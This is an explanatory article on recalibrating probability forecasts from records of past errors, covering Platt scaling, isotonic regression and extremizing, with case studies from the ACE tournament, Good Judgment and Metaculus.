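# Recalibrating forecasts: correcting probabilities with a record of past errors

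## How past errors are turned into a correction

Recalibration adjusts finished probability forecasts using a function fitted to earlier forecasts and their outcomes. Forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability occur. People's forecasts often aren't calibrated. Training sometimes helps, but *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) describes it as difficult and often impractical. Recalibration doesn't require changing the forecaster, so the same procedure works for an economist, a crowd, a hospital's mortality model or an AI system.

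A hypothetical forecaster has answered 200 yes-or-no questions using only four probabilities, and all the outcomes are now known. A calibration table groups the forecasts by stated probability and shows the share of events in each group that happened.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 40% | 50 | 17 | 34% |
| 60% | 50 | 33 | 66% |
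| 80% | 50 | 45 | 90% |

Unlikely events consistently happened less often than stated and likely events more often, with wider gaps towards the ends of the probability scale. If this pattern continues, an 80% forecast from this forecaster corresponds to a probability of about 90%. Real forecasters use dozens of different values, so analysts usually group forecasts into bins, for instance ten percentage points wide, and plot the average forecast in each bin against the observed frequency. On this plot, called a reliability diagram, a calibrated forecaster's points fall near the diagonal.

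### What a correction can repair

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.80 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the same forecast scores 0.22 or 1.61. Lower is better on both. The two scores differ most for probabilities near 0 or 1. A forecast of 0.99 that proves wrong scores 0.98 on the Brier score, which has a maximum of 1, and 4.6 on the log score, which has no maximum. A forecast of 0 or 1 that proves wrong has an infinite log score. The forecaster in the table averages 0.164 on the Brier score and 0.505 on the log score.

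In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

Calibration error is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, here 0.0068. Resolution is the mean squared gap between the observed frequency in each row and the frequency over all the questions (50% here), which is 0.0928. It is large when a forecaster separates the events that will happen from those that will not. Base-rate uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and depends only on the questions. Calibration error minus resolution plus base-rate uncertainty is 0.164, as before.

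Suppose a correction applies a strictly increasing function to each stated probability, so that a higher forecast always stays higher. The four rows still contain the same questions, so their observed frequencies stay the same. The correction can therefore change the calibration error but not the resolution or uncertainty. Even a perfect correction would only lower this forecaster's Brier score from 0.164 to 0.157, and any events ranked in the wrong order would stay that way.

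The argument also applies to scores other than the Brier score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives a similar split for proper scores in general. These are scores, such as the log score, on which forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. Medical statisticians make the same distinction between calibration and discrimination, a model's ability to tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. According to *Dynamic Updating of Clinical Survival Prediction Models in a Rapidly Changing Environment* (2023), re-estimating only the baseline risk in a survival model changes its calibration but not its discrimination.

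### Slope and intercept

The calibration table offers no advice about a forecast of 70%, which this forecaster never made, and a row with only a handful of forecasts would offer bad advice. A smooth curve fitted to the whole record deals with both problems. The usual choice is a straight line in log odds. The log odds, or logit, of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). It is 0 at 50%, positive above and negative below, and it has no upper or lower limit, so a line drawn in log odds always leads back to a probability between 0 and 1. With p for the original forecast and q for the corrected one, the equation is

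logit(q) = a + b·logit(p)

The slope b corrects forecasts that are too close to 50% or too far from it. A slope above 1 moves them away from 50%, and a slope between 0 and 1 moves them towards it. The intercept a shifts every forecast towards yes if it is positive and towards no if it is negative. When a = 0 and b = 1, the forecasts don't change.

A forecast of 0.70 has log odds of ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.847. With a = 0 and b = 1.5, the log odds become 1.271, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.78. With b = √3, or about 1.73, they become 1.468 and the probability about 0.81. A forecast of 0.30 travels the same distance downwards, to 0.22 or 0.19, and 0.50 stays where it is. (Multiplying the log odds of a crowd's combined forecast in this way is the usual form of extremizing.)

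A negative intercept suits a forecaster who expects too many events to happen. With a = −0.5 and b = 1, the log odds of 0.70 fall from 0.847 to 0.347 and the forecast drops to 0.59. The same correction takes 0.50 to 0.38 and 0.90 to 0.85. The intercept and slope can also have opposite effects. With a = −0.5 and b = 1.5, a forecast of 0.70 ends at 0.68 because the intercept subtracts slightly more than the slope adds. Under that correction, forecasts above 0.73 rise and forecasts below it fall. In general, a forecast stays the same when its log odds equal a/(1−b).

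An intercept also makes the correction depend on how a question is worded, as *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) points out. With a = −0.5 and b = 1, a 0.70 chance of yes becomes 0.59, which leaves 0.41 for no. If an analyst reversed the question and put 0.30 through the formula, the result would be 0.21 instead of 0.41. New questions therefore have to follow the same convention about what counts as "yes" as the questions in the record.

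Analysts find a and b by maximum likelihood. For any trial pair of values, the formula turns each past forecast p into a corrected forecast q, which gives the actual outcome a probability of q if the event happened and 1−q if it did not. Multiplying these probabilities over the whole record gives the likelihood, and analysts choose the a and b that make it largest. The same pair minimises the mean log score on the record. This procedure is logistic regression, with the past outcomes as the dependent variable and the log odds of the past forecasts as the only explanatory variable. Because the log odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, analysts first adjust forecasts of 0 and 1 slightly, for example to 0.001 and 0.999.

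For the forecaster in the table, the fit gives a = 0, because the errors above and below 50% are symmetric, and b ≈ 1.59. The curve changes 80% to 90.1% and 60% to 65.6%, close to the observed 90% and 66%, so these two parameters remove nearly all of the calibration error. But this result is for the same 200 questions used to estimate the slope, and a slope estimated from 200 questions has sampling error. A fair test needs held-out questions, which are not used in the fitting.

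When data are scarce, an analyst can fix the slope b at 1 and fit only the intercept. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* describes this intercept-only update for hospital models, along with a "logistic calibration" that adjusts both the intercept and the slope.

### Isotonic regression

A straight line in log odds can fit some patterns of error badly, such as when a forecaster is accurate up to 60% and far too confident above it. Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected forecast never falls as the original forecast rises. It finds the curve with the smallest squared error on the record among all the curves that meet this condition.

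The standard algorithm averages neighbouring outcomes wherever they fall as the forecasts rise. Suppose four forecasts, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, have outcomes 0, 1, 0 and 1. The outcomes fall between the forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6, so the algorithm merges those two and gives both their average outcome, 0.5. The sequence is now 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, which never falls, so the algorithm stops. In a longer record, a merged group's average may be higher than the value that follows it, so the algorithm keeps merging until no falls remain, which leaves a curve that rises in steps.

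The steps at the ends of this staircase are too extreme. Because one event happened, the correction changes the next forecast of 0.8 to 1, and if that event then fails to occur, the log score is infinite. This is overfitting, where a correction fits accidents in a particular record and so helps on past questions but not on new ones. A longer record reduces the problem because each step is based on more events. Pooling can also erase part of the forecasts' ranking, although isotonic regression never reverses it. The original forecasts ranked 0.6 above 0.4, but the corrected ones are tied.

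### Where the methods came from

David Cox proposed the regression of outcomes on log odds in 1958 as a way of checking predictions, in *Two further applications of a model for binary regression*. Berger and Schmid (2020), in *Assessing the Calibration of Subdistribution Hazard Models in Discrete Time*, adapt his method to medical risk models and explain how to read the results. An intercept above 0 means that the predictions were too low on the whole, and one below 0 that they were too high. A slope above 1 means that the predictions varied too little, and a slope between 0 and 1 that they varied too much. A negative slope means that outcomes were less likely when the predictions were higher. They also set out a joint test of whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, along with separate tests for each. An analyst can use the same regression to correct new forecasts by passing them through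 the fitted line.

*Calibration of Probabilities*, a technical report by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips for American defence research offices, reviewed psychologists' research on the errors of human judges. The research findings varied greatly by profession. Murphy and Robert Winkler found that weather forecasters, who make many forecasts and learn the outcomes quickly, were nearly perfectly calibrated. Physicians in a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead gave probabilities of pneumonia as high as 0.88 where the true rate was about 0.14. Psychologists call the two-parameter curve the linear-in-log-odds function and write its slope as γ and its intercept as ln(δ), so that γ = b and δ = exp(a). They first used it to describe how people distort probabilities when choosing between risky options, and later to undo the distortion.

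Machine learning researchers arrived at the same curve separately. A support vector machine sorts cases into two classes using a score that is not a probability. In 1999 John Platt proposed converting the score f into a probability with the function 1/(1 + exp(Af + B)), fitting A and B by maximum likelihood. If f is the log odds of a forecast, this is the equation above with b = −A and a = −B, and that use is now also called Platt scaling.

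Platt added a safeguard for short records. If every event in the record had a higher forecast than every non-event, the likelihood would keep growing as b grew, and the fitted curve would jump from 0 to 1. Platt therefore replaced the outcomes 1 and 0 with less extreme targets. With N₊ events and N₋ non-events in the record, the targets are (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2). Two of each give 0.75 and 0.25, while a hundred of each give 0.99 and 0.01, so the safeguard weakens as the record grows. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, later proved that the fitting problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck on a solution that isn't the best. They also showed that it has a single solution unless all the scores in the record are equal, since a forecaster who always says 60% gives no information about slope. Their note also corrects an error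 in Platt's published code.

The pooling algorithm for isotonic regression dates from 1955, before any of this work on classifiers. Zadrozny and Elkan compared ten ways of getting usable probabilities out of classifiers in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, and by 2002 they had applied isotonic regression to the problem.

In *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) measured how much data Platt scaling and isotonic regression each require. They corrected the outputs of nine types of model on eight classification problems, using records that doubled in size from 32 to 8,192 cases. Platt scaling gave the lower squared error for all nine types on small records, until the records reached somewhere between 200 and 1,000 cases. With 1,000 cases or more, isotonic regression always did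 as well or better. Models that were already well calibrated gained little from either method at any size, and on small records the correction made them worse. These thresholds come from classifiers facing thousands of similar cases, and a forecaster who answers varied questions about world affairs may well need more cases.

Their results also indicate which curve suits which errors. Boosted trees and support vector machines push probabilities towards the middle, and Platt's S-shaped function fits that error well. Naive Bayes classifiers, which treat related pieces of evidence as independent, push probabilities towards 0 and 1, and isotonic regression corrected that error better than Platt's function did.

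An analyst can combine several correction curves instead of choosing one. In *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2021) corrected forecasts from 27 influenza models with a weighted mixture of a free-form curve, a two-parameter curve and no correction. They included the uncorrected forecast to guard against overfitting. They tested the mixture on each of nine flu seasons in turn, fitting it to the other eight. The log score improved for almost every model on forecasts one to four weeks ahead, and for about three-quarters of the models on season-long targets such as the week of the peak.

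### Recalibrating a whole distribution

Many forecasts spread probability over more than two outcomes. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) extends the linear-in-log-odds function to these forecasts by choosing one category as a baseline, then shifting and scaling the log of the ratio of each other category's probability to the baseline's. Han and Budescu use a single parameter instead. Their data come from the 2001 to 2017 rounds of the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which experts divide 100% among ranges, or bins, of future inflation, economic growth and unemployment. The data cover 99 experts and roughly 10,000 usable forecasts for each indicator.

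Their formula pivots on 1/C, where C is the number of bins, in place of 50%. Translated into a and b, it is

logit(q) = (b − 1)·ln(C − 1) + b·logit(p)

so the slope fixes the intercept, and with two bins the intercept is 0. They apply the formula to cumulative probabilities (the chance that inflation falls in a given bin or any lower one) and choose b to minimise an ordinal Brier score, which averages the ordinary Brier score over every way of cutting the ordered bins in two.

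The correction can also shift a forecast up or down, as one of Han and Budescu's examples shows. In early 2001 an expert gave probabilities of 15%, 50%, 30% and 5% to the fourth to seventh of nine inflation bins, and inflation landed in the sixth. The best slope for this forecast was 0.62, which cut the score from 0.112 to 0.062. Han and Budescu describe the change as de-extremizing, but the formula also implies an intercept of about −0.79 here, which lowers every cumulative probability and so moves the forecast towards higher inflation. The corrected probabilities are 13%, 27%, 34% and 26%, so part of the gain came from shifting the forecast towards the bin where inflation landed.

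Han and Budescu fitted a separate slope to each forecast after its outcome was known, which lowered the score by an average of 57% for inflation, 45% for growth and 57% for unemployment. They treat these figures as a proof of concept, since no one could have known the slopes before the outcomes. In their practical test, they fitted a slope to the experts' average distribution in one period and applied it to individual forecasts in the next. The table gives mean scores before and after this correction.

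| Forecast for | Inflation | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.090 → 0.061 | 0.186 → 0.127 | 0.071 → 0.048 |
| Next year | 0.255 → 0.252 | 0.365 → 0.406 | 0.168 → 0.175 |
| Year after next | 0.275 → 0.365 | 0.320 → 0.472 | 0.263 → 0.305 |
| Five or six years ahead | 0.320 → 0.333 | 0.364 → 0.369 | 0.527 → 0.594 |

For the current year, the correction reduced the score by almost a third on all three indicators and improved 7,609 of 9,667 individual forecasts. These forecasts are not fully independent, because all the experts in a given year faced the same outcome, and the period covers only 17 annual figures per indicator. At the longer horizons, the correction made the scores worse in eight of nine comparisons. Part of the difficulty is that an analyst can fit a slope only to forecasts whose outcomes are known, so a correction for a five-year forecast made in 2010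 has to come from forecasts made in 2005 or earlier.

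## 2011 to 2017: the ACE tournament, Good Judgment and extremizing

A forecasting tournament that began in 2011 produced hundreds of questions with known outcomes in four years, and researchers used them to test corrections to the combined forecasts of crowds. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the tournament as part of its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. In its call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), IARPA asked for ways to combine the judgments of many scattered forecasters into one probability. The benchmark was the plain average of forecasts from a separate group that the government recruited. Teams had to beat its squared error by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second and 50% in the third. All the teams received the same questions, about 100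 a year, on subjects such as elections and debt defaults. Each team recruited its own forecasters, who agreed not to take part in any other ACE study.

IARPA chose five teams. *US Intelligence Agencies Want to Crowdsource the Future (Sign Up Here!)* (Ross, 2011) reported that one contractor, Applied Research Associates, opened a public website for its forecasting system, ACES, in July 2011. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues led a rival team, the Good Judgment Project. Results from ACES and Good Judgment therefore describe different people, although the questions overlapped. Good Judgment won so decisively that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years, according to Collins in *Better forecasting*. In April 2017 IARPA announced the release of Good Judgment's data, which include millions of forecasts.

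### Recalibrating the ACES volunteers

In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner, Steyvers and colleagues (2014) studied forecasts by 1,401 ACES volunteers on 176 yes-or-no questions about whether an event would happen by a certain date. One question was whether Greece would default on its debt in July 2011 (it did not). All the methods used the linear-in-log-odds function but applied it at different points and averaged on different scales.

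| Method | Mean Brier score | Gain over plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, then recalibrate | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Recalibrate each forecast, then average the probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Recalibrate each forecast, then average the log odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| Separate curve for each person, then average the probabilities | 0.141 | 8% |
| Separate curve for each person, then average the log odds | 0.110 | 28.2% |

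These gains imply a Brier score of about 0.153 for the plain average. Turner and colleagues tested each method on held-out questions using ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the questions at random into ten groups, fitted each method to nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until they had tested on every group. The 95% confidence interval for the 21.9% gain runs from 8.8% to 35.4%, so the size of the benefit, estimated from 176 questions, is quite uncertain.

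When forecasts are averaged as probabilities, it matters whether they are recalibrated before or after averaging, because the correction is a curve on that scale. Suppose two people say 0.50 and 0.90, and the correction has a = 0 and b = 2. Averaging first gives 0.70, which the correction raises to 0.84. Recalibrating first gives 0.50 and 0.99, which average 0.74. In log odds the correction is a straight line, and both orders give 0.90. The order makes no difference for any number of forecasters who share one correction, since the average of a + b·logit(p) is a plus b times the average of logit(p). The method with the 26.7% gain would therefore have given the same forecasts with its two steps reversed, so its advantage over the 21.9% method comes entirely from the scale used for averaging.

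Averaging in log odds gives more weight to forecasts near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.02 and 0.50 average 0.26 as probabilities but 0.12 in log odds, and the lower figure helps when most events don't happen. But the method requires changing answers of 0 and 1 first, here to 0.001 and 0.999, and the choice of replacement values can affect the average. If four people say 0.50 and a fifth says 0, the log-odds average is 0.20 with the zero changed to 0.001, and 0.29 with it changed to 0.01.

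In the 26.7% model, the fitted slope was b = 1.158 and δ was 0.497, so the intercept was a = ln(0.497) ≈ −0.70. The model lowers a forecast of 0.50 to 0.33, 0.70 to 0.57 and 0.90 to 0.86. The slope alone would have raised 0.70 only to 0.73, so much of the correction was a downward shift. Most of the events did not happen, and the volunteers had overestimated the chance of change.

That downward shift might not help with other kinds of question. Turner and colleagues had left out questions that asked whether the status quo would last, for which it could be the wrong correction. They also assigned questions to folds at random, so a correction tested on a question from 2011 could have been fitted to outcomes that nobody knew at the time. Fitting each correction only to earlier outcomes would have matched practical use more closely.

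The last two methods in the table are hierarchical models, which give each volunteer a slope and intercept but assume that these vary around values typical of the group. Each model estimates the group's values and the individual curves together. A volunteer with many forecasts gets a curve that mostly reflects their own record. Two volunteers had answered only one question each, so their curves stayed close to the group's. Among volunteers with longer records, one person's curve raised forecasts of 0.1 and lowered forecasts of 0.8, while two others' curves did the opposite.

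Individual curves added little to the accuracy of the log-odds average. They raised the gain from 26.7% to 28.2%, but the single shared curve did better on 131 of the 176 questions, so the improvement came from a minority of questions. Turner and colleagues concluded that the improvement did not justify the extra complexity.

The hierarchical model's gain was only 8% when it averaged probabilities. The model fits each curve to one person's forecasts and outcomes, and the fit does not take the resulting average into account. Calibrating every individual does not make the average calibrated.

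### Why averages are underconfident

Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved this in 2010 for any weighted average that gives positive weight to at least two different calibrated forecasts. Such an average is uncalibrated and too close to the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) extended the result to forecasts of quantities such as economic output.

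The proof for two forecasters needs only variances. Let X₁ and X₂ be their forecasts, M the average of the two and Y the outcome, 1 or 0. For a calibrated forecast, the covariance with the outcome equals the forecast's own variance, so a regression of outcomes on forecasts has a slope of 1. For the average,

Cov(M, Y) = ½Var(X₁) + ½Var(X₂)

Var(M) = ½Var(X₁) + ½Var(X₂) − ¼Var(X₁ − X₂)

If the two ever disagree, the last term is positive, so the variance is smaller than the covariance. The regression slope, which is the covariance divided by the variance, is then above 1. This means that outcome frequencies tend to be further from the base rate than the average forecast is.

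For example, two calibrated analysts might answer 100 questions, half of which resolve yes. Each says either 80% or 20%, and they use separate evidence, so their errors are independent. They both say 80% on 34 questions, and 32 of those events happen. They both say 20% on another 34, and two of those happen. They disagree on the remaining 32, and half of those happen. So when their average forecast is 80%, the event happens 94% of the time. Doubling the log odds of an 80% forecast also gives 94%.

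Real forecasters also make random errors, which add to the problem. Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, separate the effect of these errors from that of incomplete information. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so random errors near the ends of the scale push the average towards 0.5. If the best available forecast is 0.90, for instance, a forecast can be at most 0.10 too high but as much as 0.90 too low. Taking the median avoids this effect, and averaging log odds arguably does too.

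The other cause is that sensible forecasters allow for what they don't know. Someone with a small part of the evidence stays closer to 50% than someone with all of it would. If half a crowd knows nothing and says 50% while the other half says 90%, the average is 70%. This pull toward 50% affects the mean, the median and the log-odds average, because each person allows for their own ignorance but not for what the others know. Baron and colleagues found that one type of curve could approximately remove both distortions, with different parameters for the mean and the median. Comparing the mean with the median can in principle show how much of the underconfidence comes from random error.

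### Extremizing and Platt scaling

Extremizing corrects this underconfidence by moving the combined forecast outwards. In its usual form, an analyst averages the log odds of N forecasts and multiplies the result by a factor d. Averaging log odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, because the logarithm of a geometric mean is the mean of the logarithms. If g is the probability with those odds, then

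logit(g) = (1/N)·[logit(p₁) + … + logit(p_N)]

logit(q) = d·logit(g)

The second line is the recalibration equation with a = 0 and b = d, applied to g instead of to one person's forecast. If the analyst chooses d by maximum likelihood on past questions, extremizing is Platt scaling with the intercept fixed at 0. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, proposed a one-parameter formula of this kind and applied it to forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. Using a single parameter limits overfitting, but the formula always leaves 0.50 unchanged, so no value of d could have reproduced the ACES correction, which took 0.50 to 0.33.

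Extremizing, unlike recalibration, can be justified without past outcomes, by an argument about the forecasters' information. If the prior probability is 50% and N calibrated forecasters have entirely independent evidence, the correct combined forecast is the sum of their log odds, so d = N. If they all have the same evidence, d = 1. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) models the cases in between and shows how the best amount of extremizing depends on the overlap in information, which an analyst with no record still has to estimate.

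Recalibration requires a record of past forecasts and their outcomes, but no theory of why the forecasts are wrong. The outcomes determine the size and direction of the correction, so recalibration can pull overconfident forecasts back towards 50%, while extremizing with a factor above 1 can only push them further away.

Extremizing also requires a starting point, and 50% is often a poor one. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so combining their evidence should raise the probability. Doubling the log odds lowers it to 16% instead. To extremize away from a base rate r, the formula becomes

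logit(q) = logit(r) + d·[logit(g) − logit(r)]

so that b = d and a = (1 − d)·logit(r). With r = 0.20 and d = 2, the intercept is 1.39 and the forecast of 30% rises to 42%.

For events that usually don't happen, this argument gives a positive intercept whenever d is above 1. The ACES intercept was negative, which underconfidence around a correct base rate can't explain. A crowd that expected too much change could produce a negative intercept.

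### Good Judgment's aggregators

Good Judgment extremized its forecasts from its first year. *The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar et al., 2012) describes a method for combining forecasts from more than 2,000 people. The researchers gave more weight to people who did well on tests of intelligence, political knowledge and numeracy, and less weight to old forecasts, with a time constant of a couple of days. They then averaged the probabilities and pushed the average away from 50%, using an extremizing factor between 3 and 4. A factor of 3 changes an average of 0.70 to 0.93. Extremizing helped more than either form of weighting, and the full method, applied to teams of forecasters, beat the project's prediction markets.

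Ungar and colleagues found that transforming individual forecasts before averaging them worked much less well than transforming the average, partly because people often answered 0 or 1. They also doubted that one extremizing factor suited every question, because questions differ in how much scattered information there is to combine. Experts know little about a currency's exchange rate that ordinary readers of the financial press don't, but somebody may know the outcome of a rigged election in an obscure country while most people guess near 50%.

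In *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, Powell, Satopää and colleagues later fitted both a slope and an intercept to the plain average on 462 Good Judgment questions, about 20% of which resolved yes. The slope was about 3.4. In ten-fold cross-validation, the mean Brier score fell from 0.098 to 0.061, and the corrected forecast was better on about 85% of the questions. The slope isn't directly comparable with the much lower 1.158 from ACES, because Powell and colleagues averaged probabilities, which random errors pull towards 50%, while Turner and colleagues averaged log odds.

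Powell and colleagues then added a third term to the equation to account for disagreement within the crowd. A small group whose forecasts are far from everyone else's makes the distribution lopsided, and the new term moves the combined forecast towards or away from that group, depending on the record of past errors. On Good Judgment's questions the dissenters had tended to be right, so the correction moved towards them, and the Brier score fell further, to 0.046. The slope rose to 4.8, since a crowd without informed dissenters justifies a more extreme forecast.

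Later Good Judgment aggregates combined recalibration with weights based on people's past accuracy. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 participants to prediction markets or to polls, in which they stated probabilities alone or in teams. Over two seasons and 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. Team polls beat the markets once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

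That experiment tested the three adjustments together. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues tested them separately and in every combination on four years of Good Judgment data. They fitted the correction for each question to all the other questions, so later outcomes could again influence earlier forecasts. Recalibration alone, with a slope and an intercept, did about as well as any combination. When they used all three adjustments, recalibration accounted for nearly all the reduction in systematic bias. They worked on the probit scale, which is similar to log odds but based on the normal distribution.

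The benefits were smaller for superforecasters, the top 2% of participants each year, whom Good Judgment put in teams. Averaging their forecasts worked about as well as methods fitted to past outcomes, except shortly before a question resolved. The researchers infer that superforecasters disagreed mainly because of random error and had little unshared information to combine. Recalibration also seemed to add random error to forecasts made long before the outcome, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

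### When extremizing makes forecasts worse

The main argument for extremizing fails when forecasters share the same evidence. If the two analysts who say 80% had read the same report, the event would still happen 80% of the time, and changing their forecast to 94% would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.18. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in Good Judgment's teams, whose members discussed the questions. They tested an aggregator that needs no past outcomes and treats part of any disagreement as a sign of separate information. It did worse than a simple probit average when the crowd came almost entirely from one team.

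A biased prior that everyone shares can do more damage. Suppose a crowd believes that 60% of events of a certain kind happen, when the true figure is 20%, and nobody has other evidence. Everyone forecasts 0.60, and the expected Brier score is 0.32. Extremizing from 50% with a factor of 3 moves the forecast to 0.77 and worsens the expected score to 0.49. The crowd's agreement isn't evidence that the forecast is right, because it comes from the shared mistake. With a long enough record of similar questions, a fitted intercept would bring the forecast down to about 0.20, for an expected score of 0.16.

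Powell and colleagues found a bias of this kind in 500 general knowledge statements, each rated by about 100 people. Half of the statements were true, but the average probability was above 50% for about three-quarters of all the statements. Powell and colleagues suggest that the false statements sounded credible because their writers had altered a few words in real facts. The average was on the wrong side of 50% for about 25% of the statements, and extremizing from 50% would have made those forecasts worse. For example, a factor of 4 would have raised the probability of a false statement from 0.65 to 0.92.

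The fitted correction had a similarly steep slope but also a negative intercept, and it put 85% of the statements on the correct side of 50%. The improvement came from the intercept, because a slope alone can't move a forecast across 50%. On Good Judgment's questions, the plain average and the corrected forecast were each on the correct side 91% of the time.

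## Metaculus: short records and errors that do not last

Metaculus is a forecasting website founded in 2015, where volunteers give probabilities on questions about science, politics and technology. Unlike the ACE tournament, it has no end date, so its record of resolved questions keeps growing while its forecasters change. A correction fitted to this record can fail because the record is too short to measure the crowd's error, or because the crowd no longer makes that error.

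### The site's two aggregates

The Community Prediction is a weighted median that favours recent forecasts. Metaculus takes each person's latest forecast and, by default, excludes bots. It numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest and gives forecast n a weight proportional to exp(√n). On a question with 100 forecasters, the 12 who updated most recently have about half the total weight. The calculation does not use past outcomes, so it does not recalibrate the forecasts.

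The Metaculus Prediction, which the site launched in June 2017, used past outcomes. Its proprietary algorithm gave more weight to forecasters with better records and pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. Metaculus lists it as deprecated since November 2024 and shows its values only in the Aggregation Explorer tool.

The more elaborate method, the Metaculus Prediction, had only a small advantage over the Community Prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. A much larger estimate, a 24% advantage on yes-or-no questions from 2015 to 2021, came from "postdictions", which Metaculus calculated using all its other questions, including ones that resolved later. For the predictions actually made from July 2018 onwards, the same comparison slightly favours the community median. A Metaculus employee's analysis, *wisdom of the crowd vs the best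 of the best*, covered 1,033 questions with at least 50 forecasters each and found the Metaculus Prediction ahead in most comparisons. The employee suspected that extremizing, weighting by past performance and a better average all contributed, but did not test them separately.

The method's effect also varied with the type of question. Metaculus staff examined the site's resolved questions about artificial intelligence. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the Metaculus Prediction did better than the Community Prediction, scoring 0.182 against 0.207 (lower is better). On 88 questions about quantities and dates, it did slightly worse, scoring 0.103 against 0.096 on a measure that averages the Brier score over all possible thresholds. The community had already been overconfident on the worst of these forecasts, and extremizing made them more overconfident.

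### Sevilla's test on 899 questions

Metaculus publishes its forecasts and outcomes, so outside analysts could test simpler corrections. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) compared several of them on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions. All the simple aggregates in the table use Metaculus's recency weights.

| Aggregate | Brier score | Log score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
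| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 | 899 |
| Average log odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 899 |
| Average log odds × 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 | 899 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 | 899 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 | 899 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.111 | 0.361 | 774 |

The Metaculus Prediction was available for only 774 of the questions, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the others. Recency weighting helped more than extremizing did. Without recency weighting, the average log odds had a Brier score of 0.130 instead of 0.116.

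Sevilla chose the factor of 1.55 because it gave roughly the best log score on these same questions. The next two rows use a factor that needs no fitting, which the computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had derived from theory earlier in 2021. It depends only on the number of forecasters and approaches √3, or about 1.73, as that number grows.

The best result came from extremizing away from 36%, the share of the questions that resolved yes. With b = √3, this adds an intercept of a = (1 − √3)·logit(0.36) ≈ 0.42, so an average of 0.36 stays the same and 0.50 rises to 0.60. Nobody could have known the 36% in advance. Sevilla argued that the rate was fairly stable, partly by resampling 995 resolved questions at random and partly by recalculating the rate as each question was added. Both checks are weak, because random resampling ignores the order of the questions and so can't detect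 a change over time, and a cumulative rate moves slowly even when recent questions differ sharply from old ones.

The factor √3 is optimal only in a worst-case sense, as Neyman explained in a comment on Sevilla's post. In this setup, an analyst chooses a method of combining forecasts, and an adversary then chooses what each expert knows, and how it relates to the truth, to make that method do as badly as possible. The measure of success is how close the method's squared error comes to that of an ideal forecaster with all the experts' information. Among methods that multiply the average's distance from the prior by a constant, √3 gives the best guaranteed result for a large crowd.

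The adversary must respect a condition called projective substitutes, which means roughly that an extra expert adds less when there are already more experts. The condition fails when pieces of evidence are useful only together. For example, if two people each see a different coin, neither can tell whether the coins match, but together they can.

The best factor for a real crowd may be higher or lower than √3, because no adversary chose the crowd. The theorem concerns estimates of quantities, and the extension to log odds is Sevilla's own. Neyman told Sevilla that the factor should ultimately come from data, and suspected that a crowd in close agreement needs less extremizing because its members probably share more of their evidence.

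### The dispute over old errors

Simon M, a commenter whose code Sevilla had adapted, doubted that any factor fitted to Metaculus's past would help with future forecasts. By the site's own measure, the community had been 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% underconfident since. Simon M thought the forecasters had become more skilled, or there were more of them. If so, a factor fitted to both periods would be too weak for the old questions and too strong for new ones.

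Simon M also objected to choosing factors in hindsight, since some factor will always improve a past record unless the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. An earlier trial with a factor of 2.5 had worsened the log score from 0.370 to 0.386, and extremizing scored better only after Sevilla tried 1.5 at Neyman's suggestion. Finally, Metaculus forecasters can see one another's forecasts, which makes their information less independent and weakens the theoretical case for extremizing.

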